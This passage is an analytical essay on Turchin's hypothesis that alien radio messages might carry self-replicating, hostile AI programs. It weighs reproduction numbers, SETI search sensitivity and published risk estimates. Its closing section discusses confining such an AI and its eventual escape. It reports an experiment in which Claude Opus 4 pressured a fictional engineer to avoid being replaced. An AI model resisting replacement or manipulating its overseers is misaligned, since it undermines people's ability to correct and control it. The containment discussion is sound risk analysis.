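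### Where Turchin thinks a message would win

Turchin describes two sets of conditions that favour messages over spacecraft. In the first, there are many civilisations in our galaxy, interstellar travel is impossible, and AI is better than humans but not superintelligent. The civilisations try to influence one another by radio, so the galaxy has something like an internet with viruses.

Barlow's model shows how messages could spread further than spacecraft, even if slow ships were possible. Suppose a new civilisation appears every 1,000 years and broadcasts for 10,000. At any time, the signals of about ten civilisations, most of them already extinct, are passing a typical star. Barlow's probes, travelling at 1% of light speed, would not reach most stars in those 10,000 years. Their makers would have to keep exploring for about 460,000 years before a probe could be expected to reach a typical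 star.

But a single exception would change this. Barlow calculates that one long-lived civilisation could explore the whole galaxy with these slow probes in about 10 million years, a thousandth of the galaxy's age. The AI in the message could be such an exception, since it has to control a planet's industry and keep transmitters running for a long time. Under the first set of conditions, messages therefore spread further than spacecraft only if interstellar travel is close to impossible, or if even the AIs that spread by message are short-lived or uninterested in ships.

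In the second set, AI is powerful, ships travel at 10 to 50% of light speed, and galaxy-sized civilisations are typically about 100 million light-years apart. These civilisations use galaxy-scale engineering to send a fairly small seed AI. Over 100 million light-years, a signal arrives 100 million years before ships travelling at half the speed of light. A galaxy that produced one civilisation every million years would produce about 100 that could receive the signal before the ships arrived.

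This case is more promising for the message, but it requires an odd sender. The sender can rebuild a galaxy but cannot make a 30-gram probe go faster than half the speed of light, a speed Armstrong and Sandberg think fission rockets could reach.

Turchin gives several reasons why messages should do better between galaxies than within them. Some are stronger than others:

- **Dust.** He says that dust slows signals inside a galaxy. Dust does block visible light, but most radio waves pass through it without trouble. It is a bigger problem for fast ships, and Armstrong and Sandberg suggest launching from outside the densest part of the galaxy to avoid it.
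- **Distance.** He thinks that large empty distances are bad for ships. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that a probe which can stay inactive between stars can do the same between galaxies, and only has to wait longer. This assumes that its parts still work after millions or billions of years.
- **Aim.** A transmitter can point at a whole galaxy at once and reach billions of stars. This is a real advantage, because the sender does not have to know which of them has a civilisation.
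- **Expansion.** The expansion of space makes distant galaxies harder for ships to reach, as the 36% figure shows. It also weakens the signals, but it does not slow them down.

The message can also be delayed. Turchin estimates that a chain which began 5 billion years ago, with 100 million light-years between civilisations, could have gone through 50 cycles of copying. His estimate includes no waiting time, although he notes elsewhere that a signal has to wait for new receivers to appear. If each transmitter reached only the next galaxy, and the signal waited there for 100 million years on average, there would be 25 cycles. The chain would then advance at half the speed of light, and ships travelling at that speed would keep up with it.

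A sender could also do both, sending ships everywhere and broadcasting ahead of them. The broadcast would take few resources compared with settling a galaxy. An AI that took over a civilisation 100 million light-years away could start using that civilisation's star 100 million years before ships travelling at half the speed of light arrived, and could launch ships of its own. Turchin lists preparing a base for approaching spacecraft as one possible motive for an attack. But the signal would also warn any civilisation advanced enough to recognise it, which would then have time to prepare for the ships.

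### Would the chain keep going?

The message spreads on its own only if its reproduction number is above one. The chance of converting a receiver, the earlier *p*, depends on several stages, so the formula becomes

*R* = receivers × detection × decoding × execution × rebroadcast.

The receivers are the civilisations that become vulnerable within range during the broadcast. The other four terms are the chances that a receiver passes each stage, given that it has passed the ones before. The last includes the AI's chance of gaining control. As an illustration with invented numbers, take 1,000 receivers and chances of 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1:

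1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.5.

The number of broadcasters grows. If the chance of decoding is 0.01 instead, then

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25.

Now each sender leads, on average, to only a third of a conversion in total, counting all later generations, and the chain dies out.

Fast ships can stop the chain as easily as bad lessons can. In the flat galaxy described above, with ships travelling at half the speed of light, a new civilisation would have to arise every 33 years for there to be 1,000 receivers. If the ships travelled at 99% of light speed and civilisations arose at the same rate, there would be only ten receivers. Even with the more optimistic chance of decoding, *R* would then be 0.025.

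An average above one does not guarantee that the message will spread either, since the receivers may all fail for the same reason. If the sender's lessons have a 0.1 chance of working for every receiver and otherwise work for none, *R* is either 25 or zero. The average is still 2.5, but the chain would never start nine times out of ten.

Competition for the same receivers reduces *R* further, because an AI can take over a civilisation only once. Suppose every broadcaster has the same range and keeps transmitting. If a newly converted civilisation is at a random point in the sphere its parent's signals cover, its own sphere will overlap the parent's by 47% on average. Only 53% of the receivers it reaches are new, so an *R* of 2.5 falls to about 1.3. Other converted civilisations nearby, ships and rival messages will also reach some of those new receivers, so *R* could easily fall below one.

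The new broadcasters may also have weaker transmitters than the original sender. For a given data rate and receiver, range grows with the square root of the transmitter's power. A converted planet with a hundredth of the original sender's power would have a tenth of its range and cover a thousandth of the volume. If the original sender had 1,000 receivers in range, each converted planet would have an average of one. Even if that receiver were new, the converted planet's *R* would be 0.0025 until the AI built a much larger transmitter.

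If the original sender is powerful enough to cover a whole galaxy, the civilisations it converts have nobody new to reach there while it keeps transmitting. The sender could still convert many civilisations directly, but their broadcasts would add to the number converted only if they reached other galaxies or continued after the sender fell silent.

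## Would replicating messages outnumber harmless ones?

If even one chain keeps going, the message it carries could become the most common kind in the universe. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, argue that self-replicating messages should dominate everything SETI might find, simply because they replicate. The argument has three premises:

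1. A few messages cause their receivers to send them on, and the rest do not.
2. A message that receivers send on leaves more copies than one they only read.
3. The more copies of a message there are, the more likely astronomers are to find it.

It follows that the first message anyone finds will probably be a replicating one, even if hardly any civilisation ever starts one.

Turchin compares this to a body that contains a million harmless viruses and one dangerous one. The dangerous virus soon has trillions of copies, while the harmless ones still number only a million. But this comparison assumes that the dangerous message multiplies, which requires a reproduction number above one. Turchin's other argument, about how much a converted civilisation would spend on broadcasting, could work even if the chain soon died out.

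### Ten million to one

Turchin estimates that Earth spends less than a million dollars on METI, or about one part in a hundred million of its resources. He thinks this proportion is unlikely to change much for more advanced civilisations. An AI that has taken over a civilisation would instead put most of its available energy into sending more copies. In an earlier draft of the paper, *The Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI Code During SETI*, he put this at tens of per cent. At 10%, the ratio is

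0.1 / 0.00000001 = 10 million.

One converted civilisation would then broadcast as much as ten million ordinary ones combined. In a galaxy with one converted civilisation and ten million ordinary ones, a message would be equally likely to come from either kind.

In his first essay on the subject, Turchin put the ratio of replicating to harmless messages at one million. He based this figure on Earth's spending on SETI, which pays for listening and is weak evidence of how many messages a civilisation sends.

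The general formula is simple. If there are *f* converted civilisations for every ordinary one, and each spends *k* times as much on broadcasting, the converted civilisations' share of all messages is

*kf* / (1 + *kf*).

| Spending ratio *k* | One converted per 10 million ordinary | One per 10,000 | One per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001% | 1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 99% |
| 10 million | 50% | 99.9% | 99.999% |

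Turchin's conclusion therefore depends heavily on a ratio that he took from one young civilisation. Most civilisations may spend little on broadcasting. Centauri Dreams' *SETI and Altruism* (2020) argues that transmitting to strangers who may not exist would take remarkable altruism. But a few exceptions could raise the average. Suppose that one ordinary civilisation in 10,000 spends 10% of its resources on harmless broadcasting, the same share that the AI spends on copying itself. The ratio falls from ten million to about 10,000. Turchin's galaxy would contain 1,000 of these broadcasters, and the converted civilisation would send only 0.1% of the messages.

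Transmission power is also only a rough guide to what astronomers would find. If civilisations are spread evenly through space and the AI puts its extra power into one brighter signal, ten million times the power would make that signal detectable across about 32 billion times the volume, so Turchin's ratio would understate the danger. But if every signal is already detectable, the converted civilisation is only one source among ten million.

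### What copying adds

When the reproduction number *R* is below one, copying helps only a little. Even if *R* is 0.9, each originator leads to ten broadcasters on average, including itself. Replicating messages can therefore outnumber harmless ones only if the spending ratio is very large or many civilisations start a replicating message.

When *R* is above one, the number of originators hardly matters. If *R* is 2, meaning each converted civilisation converts two others on average, a single originator leads to about a million conversions in the twentieth generation alone, provided there are always new receivers. The number of available civilisations limits this growth. Fifty doublings, one for each of Turchin's 50 cycles, would require about a million billion civilisations. If civilisations are 100 million light-years apart, as Turchin supposes, only about half a million lie within 5 billion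 light-years, ignoring the expansion of space.

If the chain converted one in ten of those civilisations, and the rest broadcast as ordinary ones do, replicating messages would still make up over 90% of the total, even at a spending ratio of 100. The selection argument is therefore strong if the chain sustains itself, and otherwise depends on Turchin's guess about spending.

### Would the messages improve?

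Turchin also thinks natural selection would make the messages more effective, so we would probably receive one of the best. For this to happen, messages must differ, their differences must affect how many copies they leave, and the copies must inherit those differences.

Copying errors are a poor source of variation. If every receiver records a one-gigabyte message five times, the chance of a single wrong bit is still below 0.5% after 50 cycles. Most errors that did get through would probably break the program. A sender also has good reason to protect the message against errors, and stronger protection leaves it less able to evolve.

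A long time doesn't make up for this. In Cato Unbound's *selection coming* (2014), Robin Hanson quotes a reply from the anthropologist Jerome Barkow, who notes that sharks have been around for 450 million years. Barkow argues that species change because some individuals leave more descendants than others, and that something that already works very well may not change at all.

Variation has two better sources. An AI could rewrite the lessons after seeing how its hosts misread them, and its descendants would inherit the new version. It would be guessing, though, because the next receivers might misread something else. Different civilisations could also create different messages, and the more successful messages would spread further.

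Fifty cycles are enough for selection to separate designs that differ a lot. If one message converts 10% more receivers per cycle than another, it will be about 11 times as common after 25 cycles and 117 times as common after 50. With a 1% advantage, it will be only 1.6 times as common after 50. Bacteria can go through 50 generations in a day, so 50 cycles are very few for building up a clever message from small improvements.

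These figures also assume that both messages keep finding new receivers. A better message can't overtake a worse one, because both travel at the speed of light. If the worse one has already converted a civilisation, the better one arrives too late. It can succeed only where the first message failed, or where both were already passing a planet before anyone there built a telescope.

### Why would anyone start one?

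Turchin lists several possible motives for sending such a message. A civilisation might want to study the universe by sending a program that builds research probes and reports back. It might want to destroy young civilisations before they become rivals, or to use up their resources before another advanced civilisation can. One faction in a civilisation might broadcast despite another's objections. The message could also be a work of art.

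A civilisation might also want to survive as data. Turchin says a few exabytes could hold everyone in it. At his figure of 2.5 gigabytes per person, eight billion people would need 20 exabytes. Sending that much at a gigabit a second would take about 5,000 years, so it would make sense to send a small program first. A dying civilisation could leave the sending to automatic transmitters, like the ones in *The Listeners*.

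The most general motive for expanding is that resources are useful for almost any goal. Turchin's draft compares expansion to launching satellites, which people do for many reasons, from studying the Earth to shooting down missiles. An AI could want to expand even if its final goal had nothing to do with other civilisations. His example is an AI told to calculate pi, which could always use more computers because the digits never end.

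Whether such an AI would broadcast depends on exactly what it wants. If it wants as many digits as possible to exist, it doesn't matter where the computers are, and a message could start distant ones calculating before any ship arrived. If it wants to know the digits itself, it would have to wait 200 million years for the first results from a civilisation 100 million light-years away.

The process could also begin by accident. Turchin imagines a harmless research program, meant only to send its findings home, that becomes "cancerous" through mutations. Good error correction makes this unlikely. A mistake in the original design is more plausible, because accurate copying would preserve it. For example, a program told to collect as much data as possible might find that it could collect more by taking over its hosts and sending copies of itself to other stars.

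If the chain can sustain itself, one civilisation acting on any one of these reasons is enough to start it. Turchin writes of one civilisation in billions, although his own spacing allows only about half a million within 5 billion light-years. If each of those independently has a one in a million chance of starting a chain, the chance that at least one does is about 39%. If each has a one in 1,000 chance, about 500 would start one. Nobody knows the real figure, but rarity alone gives little protection when there are so many possible senders. Ruling out the danger this way would require a reason that stops nearly all of them.

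### Panov's case for kindness

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov thinks there is such a reason. His argument in *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations* (Panov, 2015) starts with the first stone tools, which made it easy for early humans to kill one another. Groups that were too aggressive may have died out, while those with stronger restraints survived. As weapons became more powerful, the restraints had to become stronger. Panov believes that Earth is now entering a period of several simultaneous technological crises, which a civilisation can survive only by greatly strengthening its restraints on aggression and consumption.

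Panov expects these restraints to apply to outsiders as well, and calls the result exo-humanism. As evidence, he cites the fact that humans already sterilise the spacecraft they send to Mars, to protect any microbes that might live there, and that in 2003 they destroyed the *Galileo* probe in Jupiter's atmosphere so that it would not contaminate the moon Europa. He claims only that any civilisation which has survived must have become humane in this sense, not that humanity will survive.

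Turchin replies that people protect Mars mainly so that they can study it later. He adds that the cells in a fox cooperate, but the fox still eats mice. This is a good objection to the inference that a civilisation at peace with itself will be kind to others. Panov's definition of humanism makes the inference harder to defend, because it includes laws and punishments that prevent destruction, so a police state could meet it and still treat other civilisations badly.

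A more serious problem is that the sender may be an AI that destroyed its makers. Panov's argument is about civilisations that survived, so it doesn't apply to these makers. Their AI never had to learn restraint to live with others like itself. Panov allows that some civilisations might deal with their crises by creating AI and others by communicating, but he doesn't say whether the AI would inherit its makers' ethics.

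Turchin and Denkenberger mention another possible reason for restraint, which doesn't require kindness. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. If humans decide on this basis not to kill aliens, aliens who reason like us will spare others too. This could discourage many senders at once, but it wouldn't protect anyone from senders who reason differently.

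Turchin's last reply is that one defector is enough, but this is true only if the defector's message can spread or its signal reaches us directly. If exo-humanism cut each civilisation's chance of starting a chain from one in 1,000 to one in a million, the expected number of originators among half a million civilisations would fall from 500 to 0.5. Panov's argument therefore matters only if it holds for nearly all civilisations, though it needn't hold for every one.

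### Harmless messages can replicate too

Panov also thinks that humane civilisations would pass messages on. He expects scientific discovery to become so expensive that it nearly stops, after which civilisations will look to one another for new knowledge. He expects them to transmit their own history and culture along with everything they have received. Once there are enough of them, at least one other civilisation will almost certainly relay each message, so the information can outlast the civilisation that first sent it.

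A message can keep spreading without taking over any civilisation, provided enough of them relay it. If the number that relay it follows a Poisson distribution with an average of *R*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − *e*^(−*R*), which reaches 95% when *R* is about 3. In a galaxy where messages spread this way, the second premise of the selection argument is still true, but it no longer follows that a common message is dangerous.

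However, Panov expects civilisations to have little energy to spare and to use only narrow beams, which would make it very difficult to find a first partner. An AI that broadcast with the power of a star would be much easier to find, even if there were far more harmless messages. Civilisations that relay everything would also relay a hostile program, perhaps without running it. Panov thinks they will eventually have too much data and will keep only the most valuable. Whether that removes the hostile program depends on how well they can recognise it.

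A message can include a request for copies without containing an AI, or even much information. Turchin reports an example from Moravec, a message with an order to its receivers to broadcast it in at least ten thousand directions with ten million watts of power, followed by an unspecified threat ("Or else"). A decent civilisation might well pass on Turchin's own example, a warning that certain physics experiments could destroy the universe, with a request to tell everyone.

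*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* suggests a warning that would encourage caution and help to make silence the norm. Receivers who follow this advice won't pass the warning on. "Stay silent" will therefore leave fewer copies than "tell everyone", though it may be better advice.

Short warnings also take much less energy to send than programs. A 75-kilobit message, the size of the one Busch and Reddick tested, is about 100,000 times shorter than a one-gigabyte program, so the same energy could send it to 100,000 times as many stars. At Turchin's ratio of ten million, the program would still reach about 100 times as many stars as the warning, because the AI would devote so much more of its resources to sending it. But if the civilisations that received the warning devoted a millionth of their resources to passing it on, instead of a hundred-millionth, the two would reach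 about the same number of stars.

Benevolent senders could also use a replicating AI that helps its hosts and then builds a transmitter. Turchin argues in his draft that selection would work against such an AI. If it put its transmitter beyond Pluto and left humanity alone, its signal would be weaker than that of an AI that used all the matter and energy in the solar system, and its hosts might later destroy the transmitter.

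The first of these reasons is weaker than it sounds. Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI could leave us that light and use nearly all the rest with almost no loss of signal strength. The second is more serious, because people who are still alive can change their minds. But an AI capable of taking over a civilisation could probably also protect a transmitter from that civilisation. If so, kind and cruel programs could spread about equally well, and the proportion of each would depend mostly on who started them.

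## Why has no such message been found, and how probable is the danger?

Turchin expects such an AI to put most of a star's energy into broadcasting. A signal that strong should be easy to detect, but nobody has detected one. How much this counts against the scenario depends on what astronomers would have noticed by now.

### Wei Dai's beacon

In 2018, Christiano offered a prize for the answer to *weird question could we see distant aliens*. He asked whether we would have noticed a civilisation halfway across the observable universe that was using a galaxy's resources to get our attention. He asked the same about a thousandth of a galaxy and a thousand galaxies. He assumed the aliens would know what human astronomers look for, since they could have simulated a great many civilisations like ours. He counted a source as noticed if it had merely looked odd enough for someone to give it more telescope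 time.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, answered that astronomers should have found such a beacon easily if the aliens could convert matter completely into energy. They might do this by making small black holes and letting them evaporate. Surveys already pick up quasars, the very bright centres of some galaxies, from across the universe, and a quasar is only about 100 times as bright as a galaxy. For the smallest budget, his radio calculation went like this:

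1. A thousandth of a galaxy's mass, converted to energy over 10 billion years and spread over 10 gigahertz of radio frequencies, gives 2.7 × 10^28 watts per hertz.
2. From about 10 billion light-years away, that would reach Earth at 1,580 millijanskys (a unit of radio brightness).
3. One radio survey had already catalogued everything brighter than 2.5 millijanskys over 82% of the sky.

The beacon would be over 600 times brighter than the survey's limit. Christiano concluded that there were probably no unobserved aliens worth looking for. He decided to give $100 each to Wei Dai and to Armstrong, whose work on fast ships had also persuaded him.

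But astronomers could have catalogued the beacon without noticing that it was strange. Wei Dai found a study of 274 sources brighter than 1,300 millijanskys in one small patch of sky, so the beacon might not have stood out. He also estimates that aliens who had to rely on nuclear fusion would have about a thousandth of the energy, which would dim the beacon to 1.6 millijanskys, too faint for the catalogue. They could make up for this by using a narrower band or a larger share of the galaxy.

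### What the searches would have detected

Wei Dai's beacon is meant to be seen by everyone, whereas searches of nearby stars look for much weaker transmitters. In *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, Croft (2026) used images from the Very Large Array to measure the total radio brightness of stars within 326 light-years. He compares his results with a 2020 survey by Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded SETI programme, which examined 1,327 nearby stars for pure tones. *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) reports another search for tones, using a California antenna array that images the whole visible sky at once.

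| Search | Coverage | Frequencies | Weakest transmitter it could detect at 163 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough Listen, 2020 | 1,005 stars in this band | 1.8–2.8 GHz | 7 × 10^12 watts |
| *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* | Whole visible sky | Below 100 MHz | 3 × 10^15 watts |
| Croft | 210,191 stars | 2–4 GHz | 3.2 × 10^17 watts |

These figures are for a transmitter that broadcasts equally in all directions. A beam pointed at Earth would need far less power, and a dish like Arecibo could match the Breakthrough Listen figure with under two megawatts. None of the three searches found a convincing alien signal. From his own search, Croft calculates with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 6,700 quiet, single stars broadly like the Sun has a steady transmitter of more than about 2 × 10^18 watts, roughly 20 times the power of the sunlight that reaches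 the Earth's surface.

A sender could use a much weaker signal than this and still transmit its program. Breakthrough Listen could have detected a pure tone about 40 times weaker than the signal an Arecibo-sized dish needs to receive 100 bits a second, but it looked at very few stars. The two wider searches were less sensitive. The Californian array needed a signal 11 times stronger than the dish needs, and Croft's survey needed one about 1,200 times stronger than the dish needs, so both could have missed a message that the dish could download.

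Most receivers would be in this position. If civilisations are spread evenly through a sender's range, half of them are in the outer fifth of its radius, where the signal is at most 1.6 times the minimum needed. Only those in the inner 30% of the radius, which is 2.7% of the volume, would get a signal at least 11 times the minimum. So if Earth were within range of 25 such senders, all on the right frequency, the Californian array would still have about an even chance of missing them all.

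The array could, however, detect a greedy AI from nearly 6 million light-years away, more than twice the distance to the Andromeda Galaxy, if the AI put 1% of the output of a star like the Sun into a single tone at these low frequencies. The lack of any such signal is good evidence that neither the Milky Way nor Andromeda contains an AI broadcasting this way in every direction.

### Blind spots

Croft's method adds up all the power between 2 and 4 gigahertz, whatever the signal's pattern, so it could pick up a data stream that a search for pure tones would miss. But stars also produce radio waves. Most of the stars in his sample are red dwarfs, small stars that often flare, and he could treat a detection at one of these as a possible transmitter only if it was brighter than about 2 × 10^19 watts. One red dwarf 78 light-years away, G 133-48, emits steady radio waves. It spins very fast, so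 magnetic activity is the natural explanation, but its radio brightness alone can't distinguish it from a transmitter of the same power.

A search can also miss a strong signal if it is confined to one channel. Croft considers a 60-megawatt transmitter about 650 light-years away that beams continuously at Earth. Its signal would be over 100,000 times brighter than his typical limit if it were spread over many channels, but if it were all in one channel, the software that removes human interference would almost certainly delete it.

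The survey could also have missed a brief signal, because it photographed each star for only a few seconds, up to four times in nine years. Suppose a sender has one beam and points it for a second at each of the 2.3 million Sun-like stars within 1,000 light-years in turn. The beam would return to each star every 27 days, and four five-second observations would have about one chance in 100,000 of catching it. James and Gregory Benford, who use cost to predict what an interstellar beacon would look like, recommend paying attention to brief events.

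Fewer searches have looked for laser signals. *Optical SETI at ESO in the 2040s* (2025) notes that most searches so far have used radio, and *The Local Galactic Transient Survey Applied to an Optical Search* (2025) notes that few have covered visible or near-infrared light. Among the larger efforts listed in *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), observations of 5,600 stars from the Keck observatory found no trace of a laser, and a five-year search of 13,000 Sun-like stars produced one interesting candidate. Another search, of 4,605 stars within 200 light-years, recorded 14 events, and only one remains unexplained, which is far from enough to show that anyone sent a message.

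*Earth Detecting Earth* (2025) finds that a telescope using present technology could detect a seven-kilowatt laser array on Earth, used for communicating with spacecraft, against the glare of the Sun from 150 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. The glare also fades with distance, so the laser power required grows only in proportion to the distance. For the same telescope to detect it at 100 light-years, the laser would need at least 300 megawatts, the output of a modest power station. At that distance the beam would cover little more than one planetary system, so a search would succeed only if the sender had aimed at ours.

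The evidence about whole galaxies is mostly about engineering. A galaxy full of Dyson spheres should look too dim for its rotation speed. Centauri Dreams' *Another Search for Kardashev Type III* (2015) describes how the astronomer James Annis checked 137 galaxies and found none dimmer than expected. This is a tiny sample, and a galaxy could contain one powerful transmitter without looking any dimmer.

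### What could explain the silence?

The simplest explanation is that no senders are in range. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* argues that even someone very optimistic about alien intelligence should assign a non-negligible probability to our being alone. Its argument is that we know so little about how often life begins that very low rates remain plausible, and that seeing no aliens should push our estimates towards those rates.

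The signals may also not have reached Earth yet. If a civilisation 100 million light-years away began broadcasting 50 million years ago, its signals are only halfway here. If expansionist civilisations have ships that travel at close to the speed of light, then most likely none of their signals has reached Earth. Humans are then safe from messages for now, but the ships will arrive soon after the first signal.

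The signals may also be here already, on a channel that nobody has searched properly. The blind spots described above could easily hide them. But the sender has reasons to avoid some of those blind spots. A message that spreads by being found has to use a channel that strangers are likely to search, and a program that takes years to download can't be sent as a one-second flash.

### Would a sender hide from civilisations that are not ready?

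Barnett accepts much of Wei Dai's argument. He thinks aliens trying hard to contact everyone would have succeeded by now, but that a sender might do better with a message that only civilisations at a certain level of technology can detect.

He illustrates this with Jansky's discovery of radio waves from space, which he dates to 1932. If those waves had included a powerful message, people would have had decades to study it before any computer could run an AI. They might have worked out what it was for and agreed never to run it. People who found the same message today would probably put it on the internet within days.

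The idea makes some sense, but faintness alone would be a poor way to implement it. A signal is 100 times brighter at a tenth of the distance, so a broadcast that was suitably faint for one planet would be obvious to a much closer one. A sender could instead spread the signal over millions of channels, in a pattern that only a fast computer could find, so that detection depended on computing power at any distance. But this would also make the message harder to find during a vulnerable period that might last only a few decades, and the sender would never reach any civilisation that searched in the wrong way.

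It is also unclear whether an early discovery would hurt the sender. If the message had included plans for a computer, as in *A for Andromeda*, people in 1932 might have built one years earlier than they otherwise would have. Rival governments would also have had decades to lose patience with one another while the message was being studied.

Barnett concedes that his suggestion may look like an attempt to avoid refutation. Invented numbers make the effect easier to see. Suppose that before anyone searched, we thought there was a 90% chance of no sender in range, a 9% chance of a loud one and a 1% chance of a selective one. Suppose also that we had a 95% chance of noticing a loud sender and no chance of noticing a selective one.

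| | Before searching | After finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No sender in range | 90% | 98.4% |
| Loud sender | 9% | 0.5% |
| Selective sender | 1% | 1.1% |

The selective sender is now the more likely of the two, but only because the silence has nearly ruled out the other. The chance of a selective sender has barely changed, while the overall chance of a sender has fallen from 10% to 1.6%. Anyone who still thinks the danger is large must have thought a selective sender quite likely to begin with, and Barnett's argument about 1932 is too weak to justify that view.

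The hypothesis does, however, predict that we should find a message fairly soon or not at all. Data centres can already run programs the size of Mistral Large 4, so a sender that was waiting for receivers with enough computing power has little reason to stay hidden from us now. The sender also has to reach us before our vulnerable period ends. Each better search that finds nothing is therefore evidence against the hypothesis. For a short time, a defender could still reply that we need slightly better computers first.

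### The published estimates

Barnett has published the only overall figure with a stated construction. He thinks there is roughly a 99% chance that at least one of the objections he discusses, such as fast ships or the lack of visible aliens, makes the risk minimal. If none of them does, he puts the chance that SETI will directly cause human extinction in the next 1,000 years at 10 to 20%. The total is

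0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1% to 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2%.

He calls this estimate "highly non-robust". It depends mostly on his 99% confidence in the objections. At 90% confidence, the risk would be 1 to 2%, and at 99.9% it would be 0.01 to 0.02%. The chance of extinction if the objections fail matters less, because even if it were 100%, the total risk would rise only to 1%.

The two objections could fail together. For example, if large-scale engineering in space is much harder than it looks, ships will be slow and settled regions will be hard to see. If each objection has a 90% chance of being right and they are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one is right. If they always failed together, that chance would stay at 90%, and the risk would be ten times higher.

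A commenter who replied to Barnett thought the whole idea was hopeless, even if there were expansionist aliens nearby. He guessed the chance that a message designed for humans in particular would pass each step:

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Humans can make sense of the message | 1% |
| The code suits their computers | 10% |
| The program arrives intact | 1% |
| They have enough computing power | 1% |
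| The message contains enough information | 100% |
| Nobody stops the process when it starts to look dangerous | 10% |

These probabilities multiply to one in a hundred million. For a message not aimed at anyone in particular, he put the probability of several steps at zero, so his result depends above all on whether the sender knows about humans. A sender more than about 100 light-years away can't have heard our radio broadcasts, and a self-replicating message is meant for strangers anyway. But he was far too confident in choosing zero, because nobody has shown that lessons in arithmetic and logic cannot teach a stranger to run a program.

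The commenter said he could multiply the figures because each assumed success at the earlier steps. It is hard to believe that he made that assumption throughout. Aliens who had taught us their code and made it run on our computers would surely know how to repeat a message and correct errors. If we raise the chance that the program arrives intact from 1% to nearly 100%, the overall probability becomes one in a million. Raising the figure for computing power in the same way would bring it to one in 10,000. He admitted that the numbers were rough guesses.

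The other assessments are qualitative. Hippke and Learned call the risk "very small (but not zero)" without deriving it. They discuss what to do with a message that has already arrived, and their most important assumption is a guess that malicious senders are rare.

Turchin, writing alone, accepted that one might regard the risk as minor, but he and Denkenberger rank it among the three biggest risks connected with aliens. The other two are that aliens do not exist, which might mean that something destroys every civilisation, and that we live in a simulation they created. A risk could easily rank that high on this list and still be minor. Turchin and Denkenberger do estimate the probability of a physical invasion this century, at about one in 40 million, by assuming that aliens were equally likely to arrive at any time in the Earth's history. That method doesn't work for messages, which could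 have been passing the Earth since before there were people to receive them.

The paper's ranking depends most on the assumption that ships are slow. The paper predicts that an AI would send such messages if its ships travel well below the speed of light, yet its starting assumptions include near-light travel. It gives several reasons why the actual expansion might be slower, but if it is not, most of the argument for the attack no longer holds.

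### Why an average would be meaningless

The ordinary average of Barnett's 0.15% and the commenter's one in a hundred million is 0.075%, half of Barnett's figure. The geometric mean, which people often use for numbers of very different sizes, is about one in 260,000, nearly 200 times smaller.

The estimates also answer different questions. In outline, the risk to humanity is

chance of a sender in range × chance that we find its message in time × chance that the message then destroys us.

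Barnett estimates the product of all the probabilities over 1,000 years. The commenter assumes the aliens exist and estimates the chance that their attack works, while Hippke and Learned assume we have already received a message. To compare either of the other two with Barnett's figure, we would have to multiply it by the chance that such a sender exists and that we find its message.

The chance that there is a sender in range is the most uncertain part of the calculation, and nobody can determine it by studying computers or human behaviour. If that chance is one in a million, the risk is at most one in a million, even if the message would certainly kill us. If there is almost certainly a sender, the risk depends on whether humans can decode its message and would run it.

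The number of senders also depends on how well the message works. If messages convert one receiver in 1,000 and receivers are plentiful, most senders could be converted civilisations. Turchin's spacing allows half a million civilisations within 5 billion light-years. If messages convert only one receiver in a hundred million, as the commenter suggests, the reproduction number would be at most 0.005, and almost every sender would have to be an original one.

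## What should a civilisation do with a message that contains a program?

Astronomers who found a program in a message would have to decide whether to destroy their recording, lock it away, publish it or run the program. The decision would be much easier if somebody could first check that the program was harmless, but Hippke and Learned argue that nobody can do this with certainty.

### Can anyone make a message safe?

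Their argument does not cover every message. A threat to blow up the Sun might cause panic, and a long text might demoralise its readers, but either harm would come from the message's meaning. People can study a simple picture without a computer. Hippke and Learned's example is Heller's pretend message, a string of 1,902,341 bits. That number is 7 × 359 × 757, so a reader could guess that the bits form seven pictures of 359 by 757 pixels, and print them on paper.

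Larger messages need a computer to decode them. At one step a second, a person would need 32 years for a billion steps of decompression, and a one-gigabyte program has 8 billion bits to unpack. Even a document can contain code. Many scientists write their equations in TeX, a typesetting system whose files look like text with extra symbols, but TeX is also a full programming language. To unpack a compressed message, a computer also has to run the sender's instructions. Hippke and Learned conclude that people who only wanted to look at the message would already be running alien code.

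They are right that this rules out certainty, but unpacking a program is much less dangerous than running it, because the unpacked file does nothing until somebody runs it. Receivers who have learned the compression scheme can write their own software to reverse it, and can limit that software to reading bits, writing bits and stopping after a set number of steps. To attack them at this stage, the sender would have to exploit a mistake in software it had never seen, which is the kind of blind guess that Leech showed to be hopeless.

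Inspecting the program may not reveal what it would do. Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and the same limit applies to whether it will ever do something harmful. People can still prove that a particular program is safe, but this is practical mainly for small programs written with a proof in mind, so a huge AI from an unknown sender would be among the hardest programs to prove safe.

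The receivers could also run the program in isolation. Hippke and Learned imagine a computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it at any moment. They think even this would fail because of the people in charge. Humans gain nothing from an AI they never communicate with, and any exchange useful to them also gives the AI a way to influence them. If the news got out, the public might also want to release the AI.

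They go too far in calling even well-designed isolation useless, since nobody has a superintelligence to test it on. Cooper mentions an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which its model Claude Opus 4 pressured a fictional engineer so that it would not be replaced. This is evidence that an AI may try to influence the people who control it, but not that careful people would give in.

### Does a small chance every year make release certain?

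Hippke and Learned then argue that if the AI has any chance of getting out in a given period, it will be free eventually. Suppose that *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the chances of release in each year, given that it has not happened already. The chance that the AI is still confined after *n* years is

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ).

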